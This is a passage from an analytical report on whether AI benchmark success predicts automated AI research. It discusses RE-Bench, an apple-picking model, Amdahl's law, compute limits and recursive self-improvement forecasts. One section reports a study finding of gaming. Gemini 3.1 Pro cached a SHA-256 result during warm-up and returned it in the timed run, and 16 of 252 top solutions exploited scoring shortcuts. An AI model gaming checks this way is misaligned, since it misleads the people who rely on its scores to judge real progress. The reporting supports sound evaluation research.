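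| Designing evaluations | High, because people must check the grades | Days to weeks | High | Uncertain until models have tried to exploit the test | Partly |
| Choosing or dropping a research direction | Very high | Months to years | Very high | Low, since nobody sees how the rejected options would have done | No |

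## How far does success on scored tasks predict the automation of AI research?

Success on scored tasks predicts fairly well which research tasks AI agents will take over first, but it predicts rather poorly how much faster research as a whole will go. The overall speedup depends on how much of the work resembles the scored tasks, how long the rest takes, and how much computing power is available for experiments. Benchmarks don't measure any of these, so forecasters who rely on benchmark trends have to make assumptions about them.

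### Agents led at two hours and lost at 32

METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) was an early test that compared agents with experts under the same conditions. It has seven environments, each with a starting solution, a scorer and a machine with one to six H100 GPUs. The tasks include speeding up a kernel and fine-tuning GPT-2 to answer questions. In 71 eight-hour attempts, 61 experts scored above zero 82% of the time and matched or beat METR's own strong solution 24% of the time.

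The agents ran on two models from 2024, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours are a total across separate attempts, and only the best attempt counts, so the result doesn't show what one expert could do with 32 hours in a row.

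Agents took an early lead by submitting solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most of these solutions scored close to zero, but a few were very good. Both models produced better kernels than any of the nine experts who tried that task.

Wijk and colleagues designed the test to identify agents that probably can't automate experts' work, because they do much worse than the experts when given the same resources. Matching the experts doesn't show that an agent can automate their work, because the test environments are smaller than real research engineering, with clearer goals and faster feedback. Many later benchmarks have the same limitation, including ones on which agents now outperform humans.

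### Picking the low apples

METR's apple-picking model, which also lies behind the expenditure horizon used in the speedrun, offers an explanation for the RE-Bench pattern. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but agents can reach only those below a certain height. The share of apples still on the tree is

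λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

where λ is the share that agents can reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones.

Suppose agents can reach half the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. If r_A is 1 and r_H is 0.1, with spending in thousands of dollars, the model gives these results:

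| Spending | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 32% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 50% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 50% | 63% |
| $20,000 | 50% | 86% |

Above about $6,900, people find more apples than agents do for the same money. The cheapest plan spends the first $2,200 on agents and the rest on people, because at $2,200 another dollar finds as many apples whether it is spent on agents or people. With a total of $10,000, this plan finds about 75% of the apples.

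The model also explains why a laboratory can't double its gains by running the same agent twice. The first run has already found most of the improvements the agent can find. Each new generation of AI models should therefore bring a one-time jump in progress, after which people continue at their old rate, whereas many other models of automated research predict a lasting acceleration. Cunningham and Shetty add that progress may still look smooth from outside, because companies release AI models often and each human discovery can open up new improvements for agents to find.

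It is hard to say how much agents can improve frontier algorithms. On what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that the improvements agents could find in March 2026 were worth about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. They also define a "low apple" as any improvement an agent can find, so their model can't predict where a new agent will stop. They suspect that many improvements to pretraining are high apples, beyond agents' reach, because testing a change at scale takes so long, and that agents will do better at tasks like improving prompts, where changes are easy to test.

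### What newer tests add

Newer agents keep improving for longer. On TasteVal, the benchmark of experimental judgment, Jaffe and Sherburn found that 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their chosen solution in the last 10 of their 40 GPU-hours, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's. On some tasks, agents now beat the best human attempt at the longest budget tested. An agent that wins at 40 GPU-hours might still lose at 400, but nobody has paid experts for that comparison.

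The August 2026 study by Li and colleagues gives the most detailed picture of how agents work on scored problems. It tested seven models on 36 tasks, including the four CUDA tasks on which agents did poorly. Each model attempted each task three times, for a total of 756 runs. The runs had time limits of 2 to 12 hours and together cost roughly $100,000 in model fees. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with an average score of 0.739 out of 1.

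Li and colleagues also rated three parts of the agents' process. Every model did well on execution, meaning whether a change ran and gave correct results, scoring 0.88 to 0.97. The models were weakest at finding strong directions early, scoring 0.47 to 0.61, even though they had a score to guide them. They scored 0.77 to 0.93 on keeping good results and recovering from setbacks, but the average fell to 0.74 on tasks that involved developing models.

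The gap between the best and worst models was 0.237 on average scores but only 0.122 when each model kept the best of its three runs. A laboratory with a scorer can make up for an unreliable agent by running it several times and keeping the best result. When there is no scorer, the laboratory has no easy way to choose among the runs, so the average is the better guide to how the agent would do on unscored work.

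Success also carried over poorly from one kind of scored task to another. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 observed a weaker model, LongCat-2.0, working on three system optimization tasks, then rewrote the standing instructions and automatic checks used with it. LongCat's average score rose by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on other system optimization tasks, but showed no clear gain on unrelated ones.

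In another experiment, models wrote down lessons from one task and applied them to the next. This usually helped, but one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's lessons was a trick it called "semantic mocking". In its next task, which was to speed up SHA-256, a standard function for fingerprinting data, the model calculated the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored copy during the timed run. This raised its best score by 0.62 without making the function any faster.

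Li and colleagues conclude that current agents are more like engineering optimizers than autonomous researchers. Of the 252 best solutions, 111 combined known techniques, 16 exploited a shortcut in the scoring, and only three were judged novel after human review. But the goal of every task was a better score, and an agent has little reason to invent something when known techniques are enough. The team tested models available in June and early July 2026, before Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were available.

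### How much does a fast part speed up the whole?

Suppose agents become extremely good at scored work and no better at anything else. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to a research programme instead of a training run. The middle column below uses 52, the speedup that Claude Mythos Preview reached in Anthropic's speed test.

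| Share of the work that speeds up | Whole, if that share is 4× as fast | 52× as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 80% | 2.5× | 4.6× | 5× |
| 95% | 3.5× | 14.6× | 20× |

If only half of the work speeds up, raising the speedup on that half (s) from 52-fold to infinite has almost no effect on the overall pace. With s held at 52, raising the share of work that speeds up (f) from half to 95% makes the overall pace more than seven times as fast. Benchmarks mostly measure s, but once s is large, the overall pace depends much more on f.

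The 52 is only a convenient large number here. It measures how much faster Claude made a program run, not how much faster Claude did the engineer's job, so it isn't suitable for making a forecast with the formula.

The formula also assumes that f is fixed, that the unscored work takes as long as before, and that a laboratory needs the same mix of work to make the same progress. Research may not satisfy these assumptions. If agents also doubled the speed of the unscored half, perhaps by drafting plans and catching mistakes, the overall speedup in the first row would rise from 2.0 to 3.9.

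People who expect faster automation can reasonably object to assuming a fixed mix, because many cheap trials can replace some judgment. If a researcher's ideas work one time in five and an agent's work one time in 50, the researcher needs five trials on average to find a good idea and the agent needs 50. The agent's 45 extra trials cost $450 at $10 each, about three hours of a researcher's pay, but $4.5 million at $100,000 each. Trials were cheap in the alignment experiments of August 2026, where the best of roughly 150 scored attempts beat careful human proposals. Replacing judgment with trials also requires a scorer that can identify the good idea among the 50.

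People can also move to the unscored part, but if f measures researchers' hours, the formula already assumes that they do. Suppose ten people work for 100 days, five on scored work and five on the rest. If agents finish the scored work in two days and nobody moves, the project still takes 100 days. It takes 50 only if all ten people can share the unscored work efficiently, and an excellent kernel engineer may not be much help in choosing a research direction.

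### Experiments need chips as well as ideas

Even if AI did all the thinking in AI research, the experiments would still need compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. If a cluster can run 100 experiments a week and engineers take all week to write the code for them, the cluster could still run only 100 a week after an agent cut the coding time to an hour.

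Agents can get more research out of the same chips by writing better kernels or testing ideas on smaller models, but they also use chips themselves. According to the same paper, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. No one knows how far additional researchers, human or artificial, can make up for fewer experiments. The paper cites one inconclusive attempt to estimate this from changes in wages and computing prices.

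Better judgment helps most in this situation, which is why Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste as a multiplier on compute. But they caution that their multiplier counts time on a single GPU, so doubling a model's taste isn't the same as doubling the number of GPUs. Extra GPUs allow more experiments at once, but not more rounds of learning from earlier results.

### Has AI progress sped up?

These calculations can be checked against the observed pace of progress, but the evidence is mixed. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. METR later estimated that the pace had about doubled, with roughly 80% of the acceleration due to AI.

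These two findings conflict less than they appear to. If progress doubled and AI contributed 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, just short of doubling it. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times is also wide enough to be consistent with either finding.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* points out that METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of a capability index instead of the better-known public one. But METR said it could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration that began in late 2025. That leaves AI assistance as a leading candidate, along with more staff, more experiments and better ideas from people.

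In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam compares models' time horizons on benchmarks with their time horizons on work inside companies. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. Naam reports that from June to October 2026, the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal research tasks grew far more slowly than METR's benchmark trend would predict if extended, and the gap was widening. Data from Google also showed much shorter horizons than the benchmarks. Naam thinks benchmarks select for clear-cut tasks because a program has to mark each answer right or wrong.

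If Naam is right, benchmark scores overstate both the level of automation and how fast it is growing. But four months is a short period, and OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give their agents. If they hand over messier work as the models improve, the measured horizon could stay flat while the agents become more useful. Naam also uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable detail, so his finding and METR's cover different laboratories and use different measures.

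Noahpinion also summarizes arguments by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas and by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Garicano and Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. Patel replies, in effect, that this needn't stop agents. He compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving famous problems, largely by pursuing many easy gains with enormous persistence. His analogy is weakest for choosing research directions, because nothing like a proof checker can grade those choices.

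### When would progress sustain itself?

A faster pace isn't yet a runaway one. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, argues that if Anthropic's pace has doubled, the company has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks a more demanding question, which is whether AI progress would keep accelerating if a laboratory's staff and chips stopped growing. The paper calls this a *self-sustaining acceleration*, and in its model it happens when

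(return to research) × (response of research to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

The first factor is how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. The paper sets it to about 1, since both have roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks, and estimates the third factor at about 6.5. The second factor must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to make research about 15% more productive.

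The paper roughly estimates that the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI wasn't clearly helping engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% for each point, compounded. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

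The fourfold figure is probably too high, and faster staff don't speed up research by the same amount when compute is also a major input. But the return per point is probably rising. Taken at face value, the rise from 4 times to the 12 times reported in later staff polls would meet the 15% threshold if it took fewer than eight ECI points. Those polls are weak evidence, though, so this calculation mainly shows that the answer depends on the return per point, which nobody has measured properly.

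In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with about 1.7 times in the economists' estimate. If the trend continues, a few model generations could close a 1.7-fold gap, but probably not a 10-fold one.

The economists' model also allows for an acceleration that starts and then stalls. Suppose training requires two processes whose costs add up, and agents can improve only one of them. If the two cost the same at first, making that one 100 times as efficient cuts the total cost by only about half. The paper calls this a growth spurt. It predicts that agents will help more where checking takes few resources, as in running finished models efficiently, than where it takes many, as in designing architectures. Some of the work that is easy to check also has little room for improvement. For example,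 a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

Agents might also become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other economically useful work. The paper distinguishes *narrow* capabilities, which feed back into AI research, from *broad* ones, which affect the rest of the economy. If only narrow capabilities accelerated, mathematics and software would advance quickly while messier fields changed slowly. Success on scored tasks would be a good predictor of narrow progress but a poor predictor of broad progress.

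### How one benchmark moves a forecast

Jaffe and Sherburn tried putting their TasteVal results into two existing models of AI progress. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points.

They first used the AI Futures Model, a simulation by the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. After AI has automated all coding, the speed of progress in this model depends heavily on how quickly research taste improves. A *taste-only singularity* is a case in which better taste alone keeps the loop accelerating. Better taste produces better models, which have better taste, and each doubling of research speed arrives sooner than the one before. Forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026 assume that taste doubles about every 8 ECI points. Replacing that with 4.6 changes the results of 10,000 simulations as follows:

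| Result | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 (mid-2030) | 2028.9 (late 2028) |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Results from eight tasks that each run on one GPU thus move the median by more than a year and a half. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the trend since December will continue and that the parts of taste TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, will improve equally fast. It also assumes that taste will grow as quickly in frontier research, with its huge clusters and slow feedback, as it does on small tasks with a clean score.

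A little evidence supports the last assumption. In the hidden-score test, the multiplier grew eightfold between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 with the score visible, and slightly more than ninefold with it hidden. Hiding the score lowered the multiplier but did not clearly slow its growth, and these forecasts depend on the growth rate. However, this evidence is weak because it comes from only two models and four tasks.

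The trend is also uncertain. The 95% interval for taste's doubling runs from 3.1 to 8.8 ECI points, which includes Kokotajlo's original figure of 8. Before December 2025, taste doubled only every 15.7 points. The data are therefore consistent with both a much earlier singularity and no change to the forecast.

The second exercise adds taste to the economists' threshold. Taste doubles the productivity of each experiment every 4.6 points, a gain of about 15% per point. This gain is weighted by the share of research spending that goes to experiments directed by AI. The gain from better AI researchers is weighted by the share spent on running them. The strength of this second gain is between 0.15 and 0.3 per point, based on the economists' estimates.

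With a value of 0.2, a laboratory that spends half its research budget on experiments and half on AI researchers has a total of 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.175, above the threshold of 0.154. A laboratory that splits its budget equally between experiments, AI researchers and people has a total of about 0.12, below the threshold. The same improvement in taste therefore makes progress self-sustaining only in the first laboratory. Even if we take the benchmark trend at face value, the result depends on whether a laboratory still has to pay people for the work that agents can't do.

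The 51% may already be out of date. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that the AI Futures Project has since shortened its timelines, after METR's report on Anthropic. thezvi thinks there is a substantial chance, though less than 50%, that a system able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027, and complains that many forecasters are only now accepting what the companies had been saying for months.
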